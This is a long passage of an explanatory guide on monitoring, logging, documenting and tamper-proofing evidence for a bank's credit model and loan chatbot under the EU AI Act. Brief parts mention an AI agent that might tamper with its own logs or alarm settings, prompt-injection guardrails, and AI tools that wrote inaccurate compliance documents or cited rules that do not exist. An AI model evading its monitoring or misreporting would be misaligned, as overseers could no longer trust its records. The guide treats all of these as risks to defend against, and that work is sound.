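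Singh's evidence on the Bonferroni correction is less useful. Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the study's tables show identical figures with and without it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, another common drift test, gave false alarms on no more than 0.4 days out of 30, which is surprisingly low. Even a single daily test at the 5% level should average 1.5 days with a false alarm, so Singh probably used a stricter alarm rule than the one described.

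The bank's monthly fairness check can also raise false alarms. Suppose the model's true ratio of women's to men's approval rates is 0.90, and 100 women and 100 men apply each month. The measured ratio would fall below the 0.80 floor by chance in about one month in six, and the bank would have about a 90% chance of at least one false breach in a year. With 1,000 of each, that chance would be under 2%. A small lender should check the ratio over a longer period before dismissing a low month as noise.

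### Investigate and record the decision

If the PSI for recent credit enquiries jumps and the approval rate falls, the investigator should check for faulty data before concluding that applicants have become riskier. In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender checks everyone's credit for marketing purposes. Every customer gains an enquiry, so a model that treats several recent enquiries as a warning sign rates customers as riskier, although their risk hasn't changed.

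The bank could leave marketing enquiries out of the count, test the change, and ask loan officers to re-examine the applications that the model wrongly refused. Retraining the model would be a poor response because the bank won't know for a year whether recent borrowers repay. Going back to the previous version wouldn't help if it also counts enquiries.

The bank should record when the alarm went off, who investigated, what they found, what the bank decided and who approved the decision. It should also record which applicants were affected, so that it can correct the decisions made about them and work out whether it has to report an incident.

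Some of these decisions can be automatic, but the evidence for that is mixed. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) compared a three-way policy, which could retrain, alert or roll back, with a simpler two-way policy. The three-way policy retrained less often before the first planned change on all five data streams with a known time of change, but it matched or beat the simpler policy's overall utility on only one kind of stream. Faster access to true outcomes improved results on some streams and worsened them on others, so a bank can't assume that a policy tuned on someone else's data will suit its own.

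### Log what an AI agent does

An AI agent is a system, usually built on an LLM, that chooses and carries out steps itself, such as searching a database or sending an email. Suppose the bank has an agent that reads loan applications, looks up credit records and recommends decisions. The bank needs a record of each step, because a log of only the application and the recommendation would not show whether the agent looked up the wrong customer.

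Traccia, the platform that Naik and colleagues described in July 2026, makes these records with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording software activity. OpenTelemetry records each operation as a "span", with its start time, end time and details, and links the spans from one task into a trace. Because the format is open, the bank could send the same records to another compatible product without rewriting its application.

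Traccia has seven layers:

| Layer | What happens with a loan agent |
|---|---|
| AI systems | The agent runs and calls the LLM and other tools |
| Runtime instrumentation | Code inside the application turns each step into a span and can mask personal data |
| Telemetry intelligence | The platform links the steps and adds the time, cost and model used |
| Observability platform | Staff see the traces and get alerts about spending, run time or errors |
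| Guardrail detection and policy enforcement | The platform looks for safety checks ("guardrails") and flags steps without one |
| AI governance | People register the agent, review flagged traces and manage incidents |
| Governance compliance | The platform produces reports and exports evidence |

An optional feature tags exported records with articles of the AI Act. For example, it tags logs with Articles 12, 19 and 26(6), human reviews with Article 14, and incidents with Articles 72 and 73. The tags help an examiner find records, but they don't show that the bank has complied.

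Traccia's export package is a single machine-readable JSON file containing the policy settings, run history, incidents and human reviews, along with a hash for detecting later changes. Traccia can also prepare an entry for the EU database of high-risk systems, but someone has to upload it.

Naik and colleagues illustrate this with an example loan assistant. One guardrail checks for prompt injection and stops suspicious requests before they reach the LLM. Another masks details such as email addresses. The LLM makes its recommendation, Traccia records the model's ID and the time taken, and a person reviews the trace. The paper concludes that developers don't have to write any compliance code to produce the evidence, but in the example they have to declare the system's risk level and mark the guardrails in the code.

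The paper also compares Traccia's features with those of eight other platforms. It doesn't measure how many attacks the guardrails miss, how often they raise false alarms or how much the logging slows the application, and no auditor tried to use the export package. The example shows that the parts can work together, but a bank would need its own trial to find out how well they work.

AI Trust OS, the framework from Bandara and colleagues, runs outside the application. It inspects settings using read-only credentials that expire after each check, and reads traces that the company already sends to LangSmith or Datadog. Developers don't have to add anything to their code, and a break-in at the governance platform would expose less customer data because the framework takes in no prompt content.

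This makes it better for checking many systems than for investigating one of the chatbot's answers. It could also miss an application that sends no traces to either service. Another feature uses an LLM to turn passed checks into reports for the board. The board should also ask for a list of the failed checks.

### Decide how much to log, how long to keep it and when to block

Logging everything costs money, can slow the system and creates a large store of personal data. It makes sense to log every decision and action the agent takes, and to sample only the technical details. Logging just one conversation in ten would save the bank money and still let it estimate average response times, but if a customer complained about a particular answer, there would be a 90% chance that the bank had no record of it.

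Traccia masks personal data by looking for patterns. This works for email addresses, but a customer who writes "I missed two payments during my cancer treatment" reveals sensitive information that fits no obvious pattern. Masking too much can also remove the income figure that explains a refusal. The bank could keep sensitive details in the loan file, which fewer people can access, and put only a reference in the log.

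The six-month legal minimum for keeping logs may run out before an applicant complains. CEN's draft requires companies to keep logs long enough for people to identify irreversible harm and trace its cause. The bank should also keep its logs until it can learn whether borrowers repaid.

It should also check the platform's settings. Traccia deletes raw traces according to the customer's billing plan but keeps reviews and incident records separately. A reviewer's approval could therefore outlast the approved trace.

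If a guardrail only sends an alert, an attack can do harm before anyone responds, but a guardrail that blocks requests can also stop legitimate customers. Suppose the loan agent receives 10,000 requests a month, of which ten are attacks. A guardrail that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of other requests would stop nine attacks and about 100 legitimate requests. Blocking may be acceptable if the agent can transfer money and a person can quickly release blocked requests. If the agent only explains loan terms, an alert is probably enough.

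Buyers should check what "block" means in a given product. Naik and colleagues say Traccia mostly works in an "observe and alert" mode. Its detection layer examines spans after they finish, too late to stop the step. In the loan example, the guardrail inside the application does the blocking.

### The logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI system logging. Voting on the draft ran from November 2025 to February 2026, and by June it had reached the final draft stage, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The German standards body, DIN, now gives the title as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), but lists the German version as a final draft. The international text therefore seems finished or nearly finished, though the page doesn't confirm that ISO has published it.

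CEN's draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international standard and connects it to the AI Act. It went out for comment in May 2026. CEN plans to publish it in May 2027 and the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 in June, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply. Neither standard brings a presumption of conformity yet, so a vendor's advertised "ISO 24970 compliance" does not make it legally easier for a bank to show that it complies with the Act.

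ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2025) names three sources of events to log: normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Automated monitoring includes events such as model drift and signs of unwanted bias. The draft leaves much of the choice to the company, which must select events according to risk. The company's technical documentation must justify the selection, the limits set for privacy reasons and the accuracy of the timestamps. It must also specify what happens if the log runs out of space.

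CEN's draft requires developers to keep reassessing what they log, because they can't fully know what to log until the system is running. The bank should review its log fields after each serious complaint and choose a platform that lets it add new fields. If the bank shares logs with an outside investigator, the investigator must have permission and be able to store and delete them securely, according to the summary of the ISO/IEC draft in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025).

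### How monitoring fails

Singh warns that frequent false alarms lead engineers to ignore or disable monitoring, though the study didn't measure this. Each alarm should have a named owner and a deadline, and the platform should send overdue alarms to someone more senior. The bank can also track how many alarms led to action. If staff closed 200 in a month without changing anything, the alarm limits may be too tight or the reviews too shallow. A manager can re-examine a sample to find out which.

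Live checks can also stop without anyone noticing, for example when a data feed fails, so the monitor should raise an alarm when a check is missing. An agent may interfere with its own monitoring, so it should not have permission to change its logs or alarm settings.

A supplier may update an LLM without changing the model name that the bank's software uses. If the update comes mid-month, the monthly error rate combines results from both versions and may hide a fault in the new one. The bank should request a fixed version where the supplier offers one, log the exact model ID for every call and report results separately for each version.

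The ID won't help if the supplier changes the model without changing the ID. To catch this, the bank can ask its chatbot the same test questions every day. If an update spoils 5% of answers, a random set of 60 questions has about a 95% chance of including at least one whose answer was spoiled.

**A log can omit what an investigator needs, even in research on monitoring.** *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* was meant to measure how long its system took to go from an alert to retraining. The experiment's log recorded the number of alerts but not their times, so nobody could calculate the delay.

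A bank can find gaps in its logs early by choosing a loan refusal from six months ago and asking someone who wasn't involved to explain it using only the logs. If that person can't tell which model version produced the score, or why the officer agreed with it, the bank should start recording the missing information now, because there is no way to recover it for past decisions.

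## Write the technical documentation and the argument for compliance

By this stage, the bank has limits, test results and logs for its credit model. An outsider can't tell from these records what the model is for, which result relates to which legal duty, or why the results are good enough. The bank therefore writes documents that describe the system and an argument for why the evidence supports its claims. Software can fill in much of the description, but the argument takes more judgement.

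### The documents a platform fills

Companies use five main types of document, and their contents overlap.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) introduced **model cards**. A card lists the model's developer and version, its intended and out-of-scope uses, the data, the metrics, the results and ethical concerns.

**Datasheets** do the same for data. Gebru and colleagues proposed them in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowing the idea from the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet covers a dataset's purpose, contents, collection method and maintainer.

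**Supplier factsheets** describe a finished AI service. IBM researchers proposed them in 2019, basing them on the supplier's declaration of conformity. They cover the contents of a model card, plus the system's origins, safety and security.

**AI bills of materials** grew out of software bills of materials, which list a program's components and licences so that a company can quickly find, for example, every product with a faulty library. The AI version adds models and datasets. It is for software that tracks where a model's parts came from, unlike a model card, which is mainly for people who want to know how the model behaves.

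**The Annex IV file**, the AI Act's technical documentation, can draw on all the others.

| Document | Software can fill in | A person has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Version, model type, training settings, test scores | Intended and excluded uses, groups to compare, warnings |
| Datasheet | Number of records, columns, missing values | Why the data exist, who is missing from them, unsuitable uses |
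| Supplier factsheet | Versions, test results | Intended use, safety and security measures |
| AI bill of materials | Software packages, model files, declared licences | Data sources that nobody registered, whether the licences allow this use |
| Annex IV file | Test reports, change history | Risk decisions, human oversight, reasons for the metrics, signed declaration |

An experiment supports this division. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) built MCGenie, a tool that writes model cards from the files stored with a model. For the 26 models that came with a research paper, they removed the paper and ran the tool again. MCGenie could still describe the model type for all 26 and the training details for 25. But it left the section on out-of-scope uses blank for 19 of the 26, compared with 16 of all 48 models when it had every file. Similarly,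 nothing in the credit model's code shows that the bank built it for personal loans and shouldn't use it for mortgages.

Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying software compliance*, found a similar gap in Annex IV files. They turned a 2021 draft of the Act into 65 questions, then wrote files for a credit approval system and a medical cost estimator using only IBM's public tutorials. About half the questions had no answer. The tutorials explained the data, algorithms and metrics, but not human oversight or risk management, and risk management alone accounted for 23 of the questions.

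If a company builds on someone else's model, it can document only part of the system. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) argues that such a company normally has to document the layers it controls, such as its fine-tuning data and the documents its system searches, but not the original model's training data. For the loan chatbot, the bank should describe its own instructions and loan documents, and attach whatever documentation the LLM's supplier provides.

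### Avoid copying the same fact into several files

If the credit model's accuracy is recorded in a model card, a factsheet and the Annex IV file, someone will eventually update only two of them, and the documents will disagree. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk with separate templates for data, models and applications. Each team writes about its own part and links to the rest. Nobody edits a version once it is final, so a reader can later see what the documents contained on a given date.

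Their example is an online shop that estimates customers' measurements from photos. The data document shows that most customers in one dataset have light skin. The model document reports slightly larger errors for some body shapes. The errors are small, but later steps could magnify them, so the team that builds the size adviser knows to test the whole application on those body shapes.

Lucaj and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers about the templates. Eight worried about duplication, and seven found the full set too much for someone with one task. Developers would mostly record what their tools could log automatically as they worked. The interviews helped improve the templates, but they don't show that companies using the templates write better files.

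The provider also has to update the file as the system changes. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a checklist that covers how often the provider reviews its documentation and whether it updates the file after changes to the architecture or third-party components. A platform can help by comparing the model version in the file with the one in use and alerting the file's owner if they differ.

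### How complete these documents are in practice

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a public website where developers share models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied about two million models there and found that 67% had a model card. The median card was only about 238 words.

Developers also find some sections easier to write than others. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,111 model cards and found that the training section was filled in most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 cards and found that over 90% included evaluation metrics, but only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's outputs. The two studies disagree about evaluation, perhaps because they chose and scored their cards differently.

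Even long cards for popular models leave out information that a bank would need. Toma and colleagues selected 48 cards with at least 1,000 words each. Of these, 45 gave no decision threshold, which for a credit model is the score an applicant needs for approval. Moving that threshold can change women's approval rate relative to men's even if the model stays the same. Also, 44 cards had no results for groups defined by more than one characteristic, such as women over 60.

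*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examines the bills of materials that an open-source generator produced for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator also scored each file for completeness. The average was 54 out of 100, and no file scored above 69.

| Field | Share of files that contain it |
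|---|---|
| Any description | 99.99% |
| A meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Intended use | 0% |

Even these scores are generous, because every file received 20 points for basics such as its format name and serial number, and a placeholder counted as a description. But the zero for intended use probably reflects a fault in the generator. All 48 cards in the study by Toma and colleagues described an intended use, so at least some developers had supplied the information.

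These are public models, and many of their developers had no legal duty to write anything. The Act doesn't require companies to publish their Annex IV files, so readers can't tell from these figures whether those files are better. Even so, the figures are a reason for a bank not to rely on a dashboard that reports a file as "100% complete". The dashboard may count a box as complete even if the entry is only "to be confirmed". Someone should read the entries, starting with limitations and excluded uses, which developers often neglect.

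### What an assurance case adds

A complete file can still lack an explanation of why it shows that the model is acceptable. An assurance case sets out that reasoning. Engineers use assurance cases for systems where a safety or security failure could do serious harm, and usually draw them as trees. One common layout is Claims–Arguments–Evidence.

- The top claim is what the company wants the reader to accept.
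- Sub-claims break it into smaller statements that people can check.
- The argument explains why the sub-claims, taken together, establish the top claim.
- Evidence supports each sub-claim.
- Assumptions are things the company takes as true without proving them here.
- Counter-evidence is anything that weakens a claim. Specialists call a possible reason why a claim might fail a "defeater".

Suppose the bank claims that version 3 of its credit model does not unlawfully disadvantage women who apply for personal loans. EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of their sex, from indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. No approval ratio can settle both questions, so the bank might break the claim down like this:

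| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't use sex or a close substitute for it | List of inputs, and a test of how well they predict sex | The list matches the live model | The model penalises part-time work, and most part-time applicants are women |
| The model's decisions don't put women at a particular disadvantage | Approval ratio of 0.90, with a 95% interval of 0.83 to 0.97 | Future applicants resemble those in the test | The model wrongly refuses more creditworthy women than men |
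| The bank can justify any gap that remains | Comparison with other models, and a legal opinion | The opinion covers this loan and country | Another model predicts equally well with a smaller gap |
| Loan officers don't create an unfair gap | Final decisions and reasons for overrides | The log includes every override | Officers rescue more refused men than women |
| The bank will notice and correct later problems | Monthly results and records of past alarms | The data feed works | Staff close alarms without investigating |

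The argument is that an unlawful disadvantage could come from the model's inputs or decisions, from the officers or from a later change, and that the bank has examined each. Writing this down lets a critic point out what is missing. For example, the case doesn't cover interest rates, so women might get loans as often as men but pay more for them. The bank can add a sub-claim about rates or limit the top claim to approvals.

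A file might contain only the passing test, in which the model approved 540 of 1,000 women and 600 of 1,000 men who had borrowed before. That file would have evidence for only one of the five sub-claims.

Even that sub-claim may be false. Suppose that 700 people in each group had repaid their loans, and the results look like this:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, and had repaid | 420 | 560 |
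| Approved, but had defaulted | 120 | 40 |
| Refused, but had repaid | 280 | 140 |
| Refused, and had defaulted | 180 | 260 |

The model refused twice as many creditworthy women as creditworthy men, a gap that the approval ratio doesn't measure. An honest assurance case would list these results as evidence against the second sub-claim, and the top claim would remain unproven until the bank fixed the model or showed that the difference was lawful.

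Because the top claim depends on all five sub-claims, small doubts add up. If the bank were 90% sure of each sub-claim and they were independent, it would be only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, sure of them all. Few people can put exact figures on their confidence, but the calculation shows why a case can be weak even when every sub-claim is "fairly certain".

An assurance case can also be one-sided, since the people who write it often want the system approved. The bank should ask someone outside the development team to look for defeaters. Research tools such as CoDefeater use LLMs to suggest some, but a person then has to check which are true of this model.

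### A tool that builds assurance cases

Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, automated part of this work for the EU Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. They tested their tool on PATROLIoT, a system that uses sensors and a camera to watch rural areas for wildfires. Catalink, the small company that makes it, has to do its own assessment of the product, and the relevant information was scattered across design documents, test reports and internal records.

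The tool works in four steps:

1. It splits the company's documents into short passages and indexes them by meaning.
2. An LLM agent receives one legal requirement and a short description of the product.
3. The agent searches the documents, reads the results and searches again until it judges that it has enough.
4. It writes a tree of claims, arguments and evidence, with a source for each piece of evidence where it found one.

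Everything ran on local computers, so the company didn't have to send confidential documents to an outside supplier. The researchers generated 70 assurance cases covering seven requirements. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in them, 307 (86%) cited a document. The other 49 are also useful because they may reveal missing records. The 86% figure measures only whether a citation exists, so a cited document could still be out of date or fail to support the claim.

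The researchers therefore trained a second, smaller model on the generated cases to judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. It was right on 88% of examples from an independent auditor's records. In a slightly different version of the test, it scored 83%, compared with 70% for the same model trained on examples that an LLM had written without seeing the company's documents.

These scores come from very small samples. The 88% is 21 of 24 examples (95% interval about 69% to 96%). PATROLIoT's product owner, also a co-author, reviewed some of this model's judgements and agreed with only 42% of them. Ikhwantri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are not legal authorities on the Act and that results from one product may not apply to others. On this evidence, the tool is promising for finding documents and drafting a structure, but a person still has to decide whether the argument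 holds.

### How accurate machine-written documents are

Toma and colleagues had MCGenie write cards for all 48 of their models, then used other LLMs to check each section against the files it cited. The LLMs judged 26 cards entirely correct and found one to three wrong sections, out of 34, in each of the other 22. A reviewer who checks ten random sections of a card with one wrong section has a 71% chance of missing the error, so spot checks aren't enough.

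About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as the wrong dataset size. Another 23% were unsupported guesses; in one case, MCGenie inferred a model's language specialisation from its name. The rest involved citations that the judges couldn't verify, in half of these cases because the researchers had removed or shortened files.

Sometimes the files conflicted. For a speech recognition model, a paper gave one technical setting as 80 and the configuration file gave it as 128, and MCGenie used the paper's figure. A bank could have the same problem if the approval score in a slide deck differs from the one in the live system. The tool should show the model's owner both values and have them confirm which is right.

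The researchers didn't confirm the judges' verdicts by hand, and the judges checked only what the cards contained, so the true number of faults could be higher or lower.

### Use AI to look for gaps

A language model can also review a draft that people wrote, and Sovrano and colleagues tested this on their two Annex IV files. They gave the files to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and to DoXpert, a tool that finds the paragraphs most relevant to each question and has GPT-4 answer from those alone. The two files had 67 gaps across 130 answers. Working back from the published percentages gives these results:

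| Tool | Gaps found (of 67) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 58 | 30 |
| DoXpert | 48 | 4 |

GPT-3.5 approved nearly everything, which made it almost useless. The study ranks DoXpert first because it gave the most correct answers overall, 82% compared with GPT-4's 70%. A bank might still reasonably prefer GPT-4's results, because someone can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, while a missed gap may stay in the file until a regulator finds it.

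The researchers then filled the gaps that DoXpert had flagged, which roughly doubled the length of both files, and gave the revised files to three legal experts. The majority still found 16 gaps. DoXpert detected only five of these, and a tool that answered "yes" to every question would have scored almost as well overall. This comparison puts DoXpert at a disadvantage, because the researchers had already fixed most of the gaps it could detect. But it shows that a clean result is weak evidence when the same tool guided the revisions.

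The experts disagreed on 35 of the 130 answers, mostly about how much detail was enough. One file described the system's builders as "a dedicated team of data scientists" without naming anyone. Two experts thought this failed to identify the people responsible, and the third accepted it. Software can't be fully accurate on a question like this until someone decides what the right answer is.

Both GPT models date from June 2023, and current models are far more capable, so these error rates are out of date. But even a tool that makes no reading errors can't check whether the bank does what the document describes if it reads only the document. When DoXpert found no assessment of human oversight in the credit file, the researchers added paragraphs describing several layers of oversight, and the file then passed. The credit system was a prototype assembled from tutorials, and the study doesn't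 mention anyone overseeing it.

### The FDA's warning letter to Purolea

In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a small drug maker in Michigan that had relied on AI to write its compliance documents. According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), this was the first time the agency had cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI. The letter concerns drug manufacturing, not the documentation of an AI system, but a bank could make the same mistakes just as easily.

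Purolea told inspectors that it used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures and production records. It had not checked that these documents were accurate and met the manufacturing rules, and the FDA treated that as a violation.

The company had also sold its products without validating its manufacturing process, that is, without showing that the process reliably produced drugs of the right quality. Purolea replied that it didn't know about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. Checking the AI's documents for false statements might not have caught this, since the problem was an omission. A reviewer needs a separate list of what the law requires.

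AI was only one of many problems at Purolea. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had not tested its finished products for harmful microbes, so the letter can't show how often AI-written documents lead to violations. The letter doesn't ban such documents, but if Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear the output.

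### Time saved and time spent checking

Language models write faster than people, but neither Sovrano and colleagues nor Ikhwantri and colleagues measured how much time their tools saved overall. The saving depends mostly on how long the checking takes. Suppose a person needs 40 hours to write an Annex IV file that contains 400 factual statements. If an LLM drafts it in minutes and a reviewer takes three minutes to compare each statement with its source, the review takes 20 hours and the bank saves about half the time.

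The platform can save more review time if the LLM doesn't write the numbers. If software copies 250 of the 400 statements directly from stored test results, the reviewer has 150 left to check, which takes seven and a half hours. Copying the results also prevents many of the mismatches that Toma and colleagues found. Someone still has to confirm that the file uses the right results.

If the bank skips the review, it may pass the work to someone else. Saram Consulting's *How Auditors Are Tackling AI in Life Sciences* (2026) reports that Britain's medicines regulator received AI-written responses to its inspections that cited rules and guidance that didn't exist. One was 90 pages long and took an inspector over 20 hours to review, instead of about four. This is a second-hand account from a firm that sells AI tools for compliance work, though it doesn't promote such tools.

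Technical documentation can be well written even if nobody has checked the facts in it. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) creates test material by having an LLM write technical documentation from a short description of a system and a chosen level of compliance. The LLM is instructed to make the numbers consistent with each other and plausible in combination. A reviewer who looked only for contradictions could therefore approve documentation for a system that was never built.

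The bank should therefore tell the LLM to link every factual statement to a record and leave a section blank when it has no source. The reviewer opens those records, compares the file with the bank's own list of legal requirements, and asks the people involved whether the descriptions are true. For example, a loan officer can demonstrate how to override a score. Risk decisions and reasons for limits should come from the people who made them, because an LLM can produce a convincing reason that nobody at the bank considered.

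The bank can also test the review by planting ten false statements in a draft and keeping a list of them. If the reviewer finds only six, they have probably missed some of the real errors too, and the file needs another check. The bank must remove all ten planted statements before anyone signs.

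## Protect the evidence against tampering and omission

After the bank signs its file, years may pass before an examiner opens it. In that time, someone could improve an embarrassing fairness result, backdate the approval of a limit or delete a failed test. The examiner needs answers to four separate questions, and each calls for its own technique:

| Question | Technique | For the credit model |
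|---|---|---|
| Did anyone alter the record? | A hash chain, with its latest hash kept outside the bank | February's approval ratio is still the one the software stored |
| When did the record exist? | A trusted timestamp | The bank had written down the limit before the test |
| Did the stated model produce it? | Attested hardware or a zero-knowledge proof | The ratio came from version 3 of the model |
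| Is anything missing? | A test plan lodged beforehand and a register of every run | The bank didn't hide earlier failures |

A platform with "tamper-proof" records may have dealt only with alteration, so buyers should ask about the other three.

### Detect changes with a hash chain

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a number usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the bank gives an examiner the hash of a test report today, the examiner can recalculate it next year to see whether the report has changed.

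This works only if the person who changes the file can't also change the hash. A hash stored with the data, like the one in Traccia's export package, detects accidental damage, but a dishonest editor can recalculate it.

In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash of the record before it. A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. The records are the credit model's monthly approval ratios, and the formula is

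hash = last three digits of (31 × previous hash + 17 × result)

| Record | Result | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 90 | 000 | 530 |
| February | 78 | 530 | 756 |
| March | 88 | 756 | 932 |

For February, 31 × 530 + 17 × 78 = 17,756, so the hash is 756. February's ratio of 78% is below the bank's floor of 80%, and a developer changes it to 82%. The formula now gives 824, which doesn't match the stored 756. If the developer replaces 756 with 824, February's record passes the check, but March's record still has 756 as its previous hash. To hide the change, the developer has to recalculate March's hash too, which changes from 932 to 040.

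(A real chain uses a method such as SHA-256, because a forger could easily find another record that gives the same hash under the toy formula.)

After that, the chain is consistent again. A computer can rebuild a chain of a million short records in seconds, so anyone who controls the whole chain can rewrite it from any point. They can also delete the newest records without recalculating anything, because no later record refers to them.

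### Lodge the latest hash elsewhere

Suppose the bank's outside auditor received the hash 932 at the end of March. The rebuilt chain ends in 040, so the auditor can tell that someone changed it. The latest hash protects every record before it, so the bank can send one hash a day, however many records it makes, without showing the auditor customers' data. This check can't detect changes to records made since the bank last sent a hash, so a bank that sends one only once a quarter leaves up to three months of results unprotected.

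A trusted timestamp gives a record a reliable date. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, the bank sends a hash of the record to a timestamp authority. The authority adds the time, signs both and returns the result as a token, which anyone can check later without asking the bank. The token shows that the record existed by that time, but not that the record is true. The bank therefore can't write a limit in June and pretend that it dates from March.

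The bank could also cheat with genuine timestamps by stamping two versions of its limit, 0.80 and 0.75, running the test, and then showing only the version that the model passed. To prevent this, the bank's validator should receive the hash of the approved limit before the test and accept only one hash.

The bank must keep its technical file for ten years, and a signature method that is secure today may not stay secure that long. The platform should be able to get old records stamped again with a newer method before the old one fails.

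### The CYBER-BRIDGE evidence record

Kekatos, Koutidis and colleagues (2026), in *The CYBER-BRIDGE project*, describe an EU-funded platform that combines a hash chain with timestamps. They designed it for cybersecurity incidents, compliance and digital forensics, but a bank could store AI test results in the same way. Each evidence record has:

- a SHA-256 hash
- a link to the previous record
- an RFC 3161 timestamp
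- the legal or policy framework it relates to
- optionally, a legal hold, which prevents deletion during a dispute

An exported package includes the latest hash in the chain and the timestamp tokens, so an outside authority can check the package without access to the platform. The chain also records what auditors read and any notes they add. If a language model drafts a document, the document's record should identify the model, the sources it retrieved and the human reviewer's decision.

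Buyers should ask what each record's link to the previous record contains. If it is only a record number, the records don't form a hash chain, and someone can edit one without breaking the next record's link to it.

Privacy law may require the bank to delete personal data that the hash chain is meant to preserve. Kekatos and colleagues keep the hash and timestamp separate from the content, so a company can redact the content without breaking the chain. But the redacted copy no longer matches the original hash, so an examiner can check it only with authorised access to the original. If the bank has deleted the original, the hash shows only that some record existed.

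The bank could reduce this problem by hashing each field separately. It could then delete a customer's remark about cancer treatment and still let the examiner verify the income and the score. The software should add a long random number to each field before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone could recover a deleted age by hashing every number from 18 to 100 and looking for a match.

The platform's pilots use FreeTSA, a timestamp service that is not "qualified" under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic signatures and similar services. EU law presumes that a qualified timestamp gives the right date and time, so a bank that expects a dispute should pay for one. Kekatos and colleagues plan to switch to a qualified provider. They have set targets for the five pilots, such as at least 50 chained evidence items in each, but have not yet reported results.

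### Run the test in attested hardware

A hash chain will store an invented test result as reliably as a real one, so it can't prove that a particular model produced the result. An examiner could check this if given both the model and the test. That is difficult for the bank's loan chatbot because the supplier of the underlying LLM won't want to give away its model, and a tester won't want to give the supplier questions that it could use for training.

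Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, solve this with an enclave, a sealed environment inside a computer whose memory even the computer's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. The test works like this:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image, and the hardware signs a statement of what it has loaded. This statement is called an attestation.
2. The supplier and the tester check the attestation, then send the model and the test in encrypted form.
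3. The enclave runs the test and calculates hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.
4. The hardware signs a second attestation that ties those hashes to the score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

Customers could later use the model in an enclave that will not run if the model's hash differs from that of the tested model. Each answer would come with signed evidence that the tested model produced it.

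Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, which they compressed to fit into the enclave's memory. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same type of processor without an enclave, and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). At these prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper reports an overhead of 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the processor without an enclave.

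If the bank's 1,000 test questions and their answers come to 300,000 tokens, the enclave would take about 45 hours and cost $17, compared with 25 minutes and 36 cents on the GPU. That is affordable for an occasional test but too slow for customers, who would wait almost three minutes for a 300-token answer. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure GPUs to cut the overhead to as little as five times.

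The compression also affects what the result proves. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the full model on the GPU. The system can prove that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but the two can still behave differently, so the bank needs a result for the version it will use. The enclave also needs to hash the bank's instructions to the chatbot and the loan documents the chatbot searches, because changing either can change the answers.

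Everyone still has to trust the company behind the secure hardware, which in this prototype is Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues cite several known attacks on this kind of hardware. Running the test on different companies' hardware would let readers choose which attestation to believe, but it would increase the risk of a leak, since one broken enclave is enough to expose the model and the questions.

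### Prove the result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to model tests. The bank would publish a hash of its credit model's parameters. For each test case, it would generate a proof that a model whose parameters have that hash produces the given output from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the parameters or trusting a hardware maker.

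Checking a proof is quick, but generating one can be very slow:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check it | Size of the file needed to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 715 KB |
| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 276 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| nanoGPT, a tiny language model | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds | 219 GB |

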